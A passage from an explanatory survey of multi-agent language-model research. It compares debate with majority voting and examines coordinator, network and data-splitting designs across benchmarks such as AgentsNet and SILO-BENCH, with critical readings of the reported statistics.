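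The same holds for any numbers. An agent with A counts in total and belief p in the right answer has pA counts for that answer. Reading N answers from agents with the same belief adds Np counts for it on average, so the expected new belief is

(pA + Np) / (A + N) = p

A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

This result applies to the average agent, but a vote taken after the debate can be slightly less accurate than one taken before it. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round. It gets worse because all the agents have reacted to the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

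The proof requires each agent to believe in the right answer as strongly as the agents it reads do on average. This holds when all agents start with the same belief and read everyone's answers. If they start with different beliefs but still read everyone's answers and have the same total number of counts, the team's average belief still stays the same in expectation. The most important assumption is that agents only count answers, so a good argument has no more effect than a bad one.

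Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. Each team had five copies of one model. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

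For Qwen, the gap between the vote and two rounds of debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods were about equal on average. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, one round of debate scored within about a point of the vote.

The agents' average accuracy changed little from round to round on most benchmarks, as the theory predicts. But these measurements begin after the first exchange. A single Qwen agent scored 81% on arithmetic, while the debating agents averaged 54% after one round. The first exchange therefore seems to have lowered accuracy considerably, which the theory's martingale model doesn't predict.

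Choi and colleagues also found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how software extracts the final answer from an agent's text. When they used the extraction method from the original debate experiments on Qwen's grade-school math answers, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to mark the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of debate's advantage in early experiments may therefore have come from answers that were easier for software to read.

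In one modified version of the debate, any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the remaining rounds. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%, well above the vote. A real team can't use this rule, because it doesn't know which answer is right, but the result shows how much a team could gain if its agents held on to correct answers.

Two practical rules use the majority's answer as a substitute for the right one. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority's, and in the other, an agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability. Both raised the two-round average to about 76%, slightly below the vote's result without debate.

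### When agents give up correct answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Each team voted before the debate and again after two rounds. The table shows four of the teams.

| Team | Common sense (%) | General knowledge (%) | Grade-school math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
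| One of each model | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on common-sense questions, seven on general knowledge and four on math. Several of the changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but the drops of 7 points or more are larger.

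More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it.

Switching to the majority's answer can be sensible. If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an agent outnumbered two to one is right only 40% of the time and should switch. Sensible switching would correct more answers than it spoils, so the opposite pattern suggests that the agents shared errors, deferred to weaker partners or accepted bad arguments.

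Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, and instructed them to maximize it. With these instructions, the agents did not abandon significantly fewer correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more.

### When an argument adds something to a vote

Counting answers ignores agents' ability to check an argument. In the gem problem, an agent that failed to set up the calculation can still confirm that 175 − 35 is 140. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theory in which debate can beat a vote. In that theory, a response that strongly supports the right answer makes the next round more accurate.

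*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds such checking to the counting model by giving extra counts to answers whose arguments hold up. Suppose six of an agent's ten counts are for the right answer, so its belief in that answer is 60%, and checking adds two more counts. If both go to the right answer, the belief rises to 8/12, or 67%. If they are split evenly, it falls to 7/12, or 58%. Checking helps only if the right answer gets a larger share of the extra counts than it has of the existing ones.

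They also divide the gain from debate over a vote on the first answers into three parts:

gain = H × R + U × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and R is the fraction of these on which debate produces the right answer. U is the share of questions on which no agent is right, and I is the fraction of these on which debate produces the right answer. V is the share of questions on which the vote is right, and L is the fraction of these on which debate produces a wrong answer.

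Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, only a minority of agents is right on 15%, and no agent is right on the remaining 15%. If debate corrects 40% of the questions where a minority was right and 5% of those where no agent was, but changes 6% of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises by 6 + 0.75 − 4.2 = 2.55 percentage points. If it changes 10% of the right answers instead, accuracy falls by 0.25 points. Because the vote is usually right, losing even a small share of its right answers can cancel the benefit of debate.

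Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones by showing a model another agent's reasoning with every mention of that agent's answer removed. Correct reasoning moved the model further toward the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length. This held for both models tested, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on two sets of questions.

Debate among four agents also beat a vote among 20 answers, by 74.8% to 71.6% with Qwen and 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo, but most of Qwen's lead came from one set of 60 moral questions. A more direct test compared accuracy before and after debate, using a vote followed by a judge as the final step both times. Across four teams and five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 76.5% on the first answers to 78.5% after three rounds. On a set of competition math problems, however, OLMo teams did worse after debating. They had room to improve,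 since on 3% to 6% of all the questions the vote was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer.

Debate also needs at least one agent to propose the right answer. Zhao and colleagues made varied agents by adding small random changes to a model's weights, then selected agents that together covered more of the training questions. This improved on ordinary debate by 1 to 2 points on average.

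In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled more answers than they needed and started the debate with the most varied ones. They also trained agents to state calibrated confidence and to take their partners' confidence into account. Their methods beat ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks.

However, choosing answers for variety can discard useful information. If eight of ten sampled answers are right and the other two are different wrong answers, a debate among three agents with different answers starts with only one right answer. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely, which may not hold in such a case.

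### Choosing when agents talk

If debate helps on some questions and harms on others, a team could learn when to use it. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduler, ACTS, for teams of three agents. One agent solves the problem independently, one builds on its teammates' suggestions, and one questions assumptions. In each round, the scheduler decides whether an agent stays silent, answers alone, sends its work to others or requests theirs. It can also choose partners based on their roles and the work so far. A final step combines the answers.

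The scheduler is a small network, and training it doesn't change the language models. The last three columns of the table are for GPT-OSS-120B. HotpotQA requires agents to combine several facts, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult expert questions.

| Method | Nine tests, GPT-OSS-120B (%) | Nine tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | HotpotQA (%) | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | Tokens per HotpotQA question |
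|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57.8 | 56.8 | 20.0 | 42.4 | 5,800 |
| Debate | 59.0 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 42.8 | 14,100 |
| ACTS | 75.0 | 69.4 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 7,100 |

Ordinary debate did only slightly better than a single agent when run with one model, and worse when run with the other. ACTS did much better on average, and on HotpotQA it used half as many tokens as debate. It barely improved on a single agent on Humanity's Last Exam. With DeepSeek, the scheduler silenced agents in 21% of its decisions on that test, compared with 4% on HotpotQA.

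Learning whom to talk to accounts for only a small part of the gain. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned partners with fixed ones based on roles, the averages were still 72.5% and 66.1%. They attribute the difference between benchmarks to "information gain", but they classify a benchmark as having it when some team beats the single agent by more than two questions, so the label can't explain why teams did better on those benchmarks.

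The comparison also leaves out simple majority voting, so it doesn't show that selective discussion beats voting. Some of the tests are small. Three of the math tests have 30 problems each, and accuracy with GPT-OSS rose from 70% to 100% on a set of only 70 general questions.

### Training agents to discuss

Developers can also train the language models themselves to use one another's answers. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *MAPoRL*, using reinforcement learning on small models, mainly the 3.4-billion-parameter Phi-3. A separate model, the *verifier*, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward combines the verifier's score for its current answer with the scores of all agents' later answers, so an agent gets a higher reward if its message helps its partners improve.

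The table shows how agents that Park and colleagues trained on one task performed on another. Three agents vote after each turn, so the first vote takes place before any discussion. Training affected only the later turns.

| Trained on → tested on | Agents | Turn 1 (%) | Turn 2 (%) | Turn 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference → math | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| Logical inference → math | Trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
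| Math → logical inference | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Math → logical inference | Trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

The trained agents improved with each turn, while the untrained agents scored lower at the end than on their first vote. On math questions answered alone, the trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1%, about the same as the original's 60.9%, so the improvement came from how they used the discussion and not from better knowledge of math. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) explains such gains with an addition to the counting model, in which training makes each agent's private critique of the discussion favor the right answer, so the agent's expected belief in that answer rises.

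The table compares three agents, which produce nine answers over three turns, with a vote among three answers. A vote among nine would be a stronger baseline, so the gain from discussion may be smaller when both methods produce the same number of answers.

Training agents to imitate good discussions didn't work. Park and colleagues selected 1,280 high-scoring conversations that ended in correct answers and trained Phi-3 on them. On math, accuracy was 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third, about 11 points below agents without this training in both turns.

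## What changes with more agents, a coordinator and tools?

On average, teams whose agents exchange messages do about as well as a single agent, but results vary widely between tasks. In one comparison, small teams raised success on financial questions by up to 81% and lowered it in a crafting game by up to 70%. As teams grow, facts take more rounds to reach every agent, and agents that each hold part of the data give the right answer less often.

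### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one of five designs. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest of the nine were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the designs used the same task prompts and tools:

- **Single agent:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** three agents work in parallel without messages, and software joins their outputs unchecked.
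- **Centralized:** a coordinator assigns work to three agents, reads their reports and can assign more, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds, and each can read the others' contributions.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

The independent design is the closest match to naive concatenation. In a January 2026 summary of the work, Kim and colleagues describe the design's agents as working on subtasks, but in the paper they treat the design as an ensemble. So it is unclear how much the agents divide a task and how much they duplicate each other's work.

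The table gives average success rates, along with the number of tools available on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent (%) | Independent (%) | Centralized (%) | Decentralized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (BrowseComp-Plus) | 3 | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 5 | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 4 | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
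| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 16 | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 7 | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 2 | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |

On financial analysis, every team design scored 57% to 81% higher than the single agent. On crafting, every team scored lower than the single agent, with losses ranging from 39% for the hybrid design, which scored 35%, to 70% for the independent design. Differences on the other four benchmarks were smaller, except for the independent team's drop on web search.

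Kim and colleagues explain the contrast with examples of what the agents did. For a question about a merger, one agent read news and regulatory material, another searched company filings, and a third looked at the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to run these searches one after another and covered less.

A single agent crafted a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and placing six blocks of diorite in the grid. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two tasks didn't need separate agents, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory.

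The silent agents also gained 20 points on financial analysis, while the centralized team gained 28. Most of the centralized team's gain may therefore come from having several agents work on a question, and about 8 points from the coordinator.

### How much extra work the teams did

Kim and colleagues define *overhead* as the percentage increase in turns over a single agent. A hybrid team took 44.3 turns on average and a single agent took 7.2, so the hybrid team's overhead is (44.3 − 7.2)/7.2, or 515%. The figures in the table are averages across all six benchmarks. The last column is each design's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

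| Design | Success (%) | Turns | Overhead (%) | Trace-level error factor | Failures relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 7.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 11.4 | 58 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7 | 26.1 | 263 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3 | 27.7 | 285 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 44.3 | 515 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The three designs in which agents send messages scored 8 to 11 points higher than the independent design, which is roughly how far the independent teams scored below a single agent. They also took at least twice as many turns as the independent teams.

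Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same total budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but some of their other figures conflict with this. The single agent and the decentralized team had nearly the same success rate, so with equal token use, their success per 1,000 tokens should also have been nearly equal. The reported values are 67.7 for the single agent and 23.9 for the team. The implementation details also limit a single agent to 10 steps, while a decentralized team can take 27 (three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds).

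If the teams did more work, their gain on financial analysis may come partly from running more searches. A single agent with 27 steps would be a fairer comparison. The losses on crafting would also be harder to explain, because Kim and colleagues attribute them to messages using up a fixed budget that agents needed for reasoning.

### What the 17-fold error figure measures

In their January summary, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent teams "amplified errors by 17.2x" and that a coordinator reduced this to 4.4. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as the single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

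The latest version of the paper separates two measures. The 17.2 and 4.4 are *trace-level* factors. Kim and colleagues estimate them from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The *task-level* ratio compares the shares of tasks that failed:

A = E_team / E_single

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall averages give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and close to 1 for the others, so working without communication led to about 18% more failures. Kim and colleagues also found that the trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own on success once they accounted for other features of the designs.

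### A turning point near 45%

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the language model's general capability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination such as overhead. On configurations left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). An earlier version, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, had reached an R² of 0.513.

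The coordination measures add little to the statistical model's R². A version with only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360. The full version has 16 more parameters, but its R² is only 0.013 higher and varied by about 0.17 between parts of the data. Kim and colleagues gave each design one value for overhead, one for redundancy and so on, and used the same values on every benchmark, so the measures give little information beyond which design was used.

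The best-known result from this model is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Leaving out a smaller term for redundancy, the model's estimate of the benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17. This should lie slightly above the average single-agent score of 46.6%, so 45% is only approximate.

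Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the turning point depends on the coefficient of −0.236, which fails both of their robustness checks. This coefficient measures how the benefit of more agents changes with the single agent's score. It loses significance when the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105) and when it corrects for testing 19 coefficients at once (p = 0.084). The coefficient that passes both checks shows that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent does well.

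They also checked the rule on software issues and command-line tasks, with eight models on each, and it held in 15 of 16 cases. When the single agent scored below 45%, the best of the four teams beat it. When it scored 45% or more, no team beat it, except with GPT-5 on software issues. However, each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task changes the score by 5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals typically extend about 20 points either way. With scores this uncertain, the best of four teams will often beat a single agent by luck.

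Averaging the four teams removes this advantage. On average, the teams did worse than the single agent in all seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or higher, and better in six of the nine where it scored lower. The evidence against using teams when a single agent already does well is therefore stronger than the evidence for using them when it doesn't. Even this comparison may exaggerate the pattern, because some of the highest single-agent scores were probably lucky.

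The rule doesn't explain why teams helped much more with financial analysis than with command-line tasks. Single agents scored about the same on both, 35% and 34%, but the best team improved on the single-agent score by 81% in financial analysis and by 2% on command-line tasks. Whether agents can work on parts of a task separately seems to matter more than how well a single agent does.

The full model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, but it did worse with newer language models. On web search, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The best team scored 48%, 50% and 48% with these models, respectively, compared with 45%, 36% and 34% for single agents. Teams can therefore still help newer models on tasks that a single agent often fails.

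### What a coordinator changes

A coordinator can give agents different parts of a task, which prevents duplicated work such as the repeated calls in the function-calling test. It can also compare reports before using them. Kim and colleagues found that agents failed to use previously established facts in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator and 11.2% with debate, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents.

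Coordinators also limit the number of messages. A coordinator that sends each of n workers an assignment and gets a report back from each needs 2n messages, while n agents that all write to one another need n(n − 1) messages per round.

| Agents or workers | Through a coordinator | Everyone to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 100 | 200 | 9,900 |

With three agents the two counts are equal, and the centralized and decentralized teams took nearly the same number of turns. Tests with three agents therefore can't show this advantage of a coordinator. A coordinator with 100 workers still has to read 100 reports, so its context can become the bottleneck.

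Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, following T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724. This gives 157 turns for ten agents, but that figure is an extrapolation because they fitted the curve to designs with one to four agents. They conclude that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning. In a separate test with up to nine agents, however, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents kept improving up to seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro teams with a coordinator gained little beyond five agents, and those that debated peaked with fewer.

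A team that mixes strong and weak models can use the strong ones as workers or as the coordinator. On web search, strong workers under a weak coordinator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one. The scores were 21% and 19% with OpenAI's models, 42% and 37% with Anthropic's, and 23% and 18% with Google's. These gaps are small for 100 questions, but strong workers came out ahead with all three companies' models.

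NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports the opposite result. It compares agents that exchanged opinions in pairs, agents that saw all opinions at once, and a manager that read every opinion and then decided. Using the more capable GPT-5.4 as the manager significantly improved the outcome. The two findings are compatible if the strongest model should do the hardest part of the job, which would be the workers' search for the answer in web search and the manager's choice between existing answers in NTT's setup.

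A central agent doesn't have to slow a system down. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, measured how long different frameworks take to answer "What is 2+2?" with the same model. A direct call to the model took half a second, and most frameworks took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds. Concordia, a simulation framework, took 31 seconds. Its "game master", run by a language model, interprets every action and updates a shared world.

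Orogat and colleagues then built a minimal system in which agents also act only through a shared world, but ordinary code applies their actions. It took 0.52 seconds, so nearly all of Concordia's delay came from how its developers built the mediator, including the extra model calls. Developers could avoid that delay when simple rules are enough to update the world.

### Roles and tools

Designers often give agents specialized roles, but a job title alone may have no effect. Orogat and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs that learn to predict one column of a dataset from the others. They told the model it was a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or gave it no role. They scored the programs' predictions with F1, which is high only if a program finds most members of each category and makes few false matches.

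| What the agent received | Yelp ratings, F1 | Volkert, F1 | WiFi, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 41.9 | 65.3 | 37.3 |
| "Data scientist" | 41.9 | 65.3 | 37.3 |
| Expert instructions, no role | 96.0 | 94.6 | 67.0 |
| Tool that describes the data, no role | 40.8 | 64.6 | 62.0 |

The expert instructions explained how to approach the problem step by step. They raised scores greatly even without a job title, so a single agent could have used them too. The tool reported facts such as how many values were missing, and helped on only one of these three datasets. With both a job title and the instructions, the programs scored a perfect 100 on the Yelp ratings. This is surprisingly high for predicting star ratings, and may mean the programs found a column that contains the answer.

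An agent can also have a useful tool and not use it. Orogat and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a search tool for planning a trip. When the prompt offered the tool as an option, the agent never searched and didn't produce a valid plan. When the prompt named it as the way to find prices, the agent used it and finished. Claude Opus 5 searched in both cases.

A developer can avoid this uncertainty by having software run the tool at a fixed point and put the result in the next agent's context. Orogat and colleagues built the same trip planner this way in LangGraph, where it took four model calls and 138 input tokens. In CrewAI, where the agents delegate work and call tools themselves, it took seven calls and 2,677 input tokens, partly because each specialist needs a second call to read its tool's result. The fixed sequence works only if the developer knows in advance which tools the task requires.

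Kim and colleagues argue that teams become less worthwhile as the number of tools grows, because each agent has less budget left to handle them. Their evidence is weak. Each benchmark has a fixed number of tools, so the study has only six tool counts to compare, and tasks with more tools also differ in many other ways. The effect is not significant when the analysis allows for this (p = 0.205).

The coefficient's sign also doesn't fit the argument. Kim and colleagues measure efficiency as success divided by relative turns, so the single agent is the most efficient design. The coefficient for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools is −0.096, which, taken by itself, means that the single agent's advantage shrinks as tools are added. The results are consistent with this, since debating teams slightly beat the single agent on office tasks, which have 16 tools, and lost to it on command-line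 tasks, which have two.

### When agents see only their neighbors

In *AgentsNet*, agents exchange messages only with their neighbors, so a large network may need many rounds. For tasks that need everyone's agreement, teams get 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links between the two agents farthest apart. This is enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to return.

If every agent is connected to every other agent, D is 1 and the agents get three rounds. If 16 agents form a line, D is 15 and they get 31 rounds. A line of 100 agents would need 199.

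*AgentsNet* has five tasks, adapted from standard problems in distributed computing:

- **Consensus:** all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent says that it is the leader.
- **Coloring:** each agent joins a group that none of its neighbors is in.
- **Matching:** neighbors form pairs until no two neighbors are both left over.
- **Vertex cover:** some agents become coordinators, so that every link has a coordinator at one end and none of them is unnecessary.

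The table shows the percentage of networks solved by teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents. A team gets credit only if the whole network is right.

| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Coloring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 89 | 62 | 75 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 58 | 55 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99 | 86 | 5 | 12 | 22 |

Consensus is probably the easiest task because either value is acceptable, so agents that favor the same one may agree before they exchange a message. In coloring and matching, neighbors have to make compatible choices. They all write at the same time, so two agents can notice a conflict and both change their choice, as in the earlier example with two interfaces.

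Some teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents assumed a strategy and never told their neighbors about it. Agents also tended to accept what neighbors told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. But some agents noticed that two of their neighbors had chosen the same color and helped them resolve the conflict.

*AgentsNet* also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents, and success fell to nearly zero at 100. Strict scoring, which requires every agent to be right, explains part of this. If each agent is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all the agents in a network of 16 are right 72% of the time, but in a network of 100 only 13%.

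Orogat and colleagues used the same five tasks in their test suite, MAFBench, with up to 100 agents and several network shapes. On coloring, they ran each 100-agent network only once, and the scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. A single run can score 0.98 only if partly correct solutions earn credit, so these scores are compatible with the near-zero results in *AgentsNet*.

The best network depended on the task. Only fully connected teams reached consensus reliably. With 100 agents, they also used fewer tokens, 2.6 million in three rounds compared with 10.7 million in 15 rounds for a network with mostly local links and a few shortcuts. Agents connected in a line did worst. With only 16 agents, they used 5.2 million tokens, about 14 times as many as a network with shortcuts of the same size.

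Matching gave nearly the opposite result. Among 50 agents, the fully connected team scored 0.24, compared with 0.80 for a hierarchy and 0.68 for a network in which a few agents have many links. An agent that can pair with anyone has more ways to choose wrongly. If each agent picks a neighbor at random, the chance that its choice is mutual is 1 in 49 when all 50 are connected and 1 in 4 when each has four neighbors.

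But the fully connected team also had only three rounds, compared with 13 for the hierarchy, so its agents had little time to correct a failed match. Giving all networks the same number of rounds would show how much of the gap comes from having too many possible partners.

### Data spread across up to 100 agents

The agents in these networks have to coordinate their choices, but they don't have to combine large amounts of data. To test whether agents can combine data, *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the input of each of 30 programming problems equally among 2 to 100 agents. Each agent sees only its own share and must submit the answer for the whole input.

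The problems have three levels of difficulty. At the first level, each agent can reduce its data to a short result, such as its largest number. One agent can collect these results and send back the overall maximum, which takes 198 messages for 100 agents. At the second level, an agent mainly needs information from the agents before and after it, as when the agents calculate a running total. At the third level, any agent may need data from any other, as when they sort a list.

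Liu and colleagues tested three open models and let agents decide what to send. Depending on the experiment, agents could write to one another directly, broadcast to everyone or put files in a shared folder. They measured success as the share of agents that submitted the right answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. DeepSeek scored 62% on the easiest level and 12% on the hardest. On the hardest level, none of its agents succeeded in teams of 50 or more.

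To separate the difficulty of the problems from the cost of dividing the data, they also gave a single agent the whole input. They define the loss from coordination as

loss = 1 − S_team / S_single

so if a single agent succeeds 60% of the time and a team 30%, the loss is 50%. With GPT-OSS, two agents already lost 15% to 49%, depending on the level. At 50 agents, the loss was 80% to 100% on the two harder levels.

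This measure is strict because every agent has to end up with the answer. A user usually needs the answer from only one agent, so a team that collected all the data at a coordinator could be useful even if the coordinator never sent the result back to the others. The single agent could also read the whole input, so these tests show how much performance is lost by dividing data unnecessarily.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but fail to combine it. Their main evidence is a second score that gives credit for answers close to the right one. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek scored 88% by this measure and 62% on exact answers. But an agent may also come close because it is missing a small part of the data, so the gap doesn't show whether the agents failed to gather the information or to combine it. A better test would put all the data in each agent's context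 after the discussion, much as Li and colleagues did with the hidden facts in HiddenBench.

The best way to communicate depended on the model. DeepSeek succeeded in 40% of cases with broadcasts and 32% with shared files, while GPT-OSS succeeded in 20% with direct messages and 14% with broadcasts. Shared files usually led to worse results, though agents passed on about as much information through them as through broadcasts. Larger teams sent fewer messages per pair of agents, even though the harder problems required data from every agent.

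### Subagents that report back

Many coding assistants now use a simple form of coordination in which a main agent starts *subagents*, gives each one a job and receives a result when it finishes. Orogat and colleagues describe Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and OpenHands this way, along with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works through messaging apps. Each subagent communicates only through its assignment and result, so subagents don't message one another directly. If they can start further subagents, the team forms a tree.

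Two subagents running at the same time work as in naive concatenation, except that the main agent can read both results and notice a mismatch. The main agent can also create a pipeline by waiting for the first subagent's result and including it in the second one's assignment. The second subagent then depends on the main agent to pass on the right details.

This structure suits jobs like the financial questions, where each agent can search a different source and return a short finding. It is riskier when two agents must edit the same function, unless the main agent settles the interface first or gives the whole function to one of them. Letting the subagents message each other might not help, since free messaging didn't make coding pairs more successful on CooperBench tasks.
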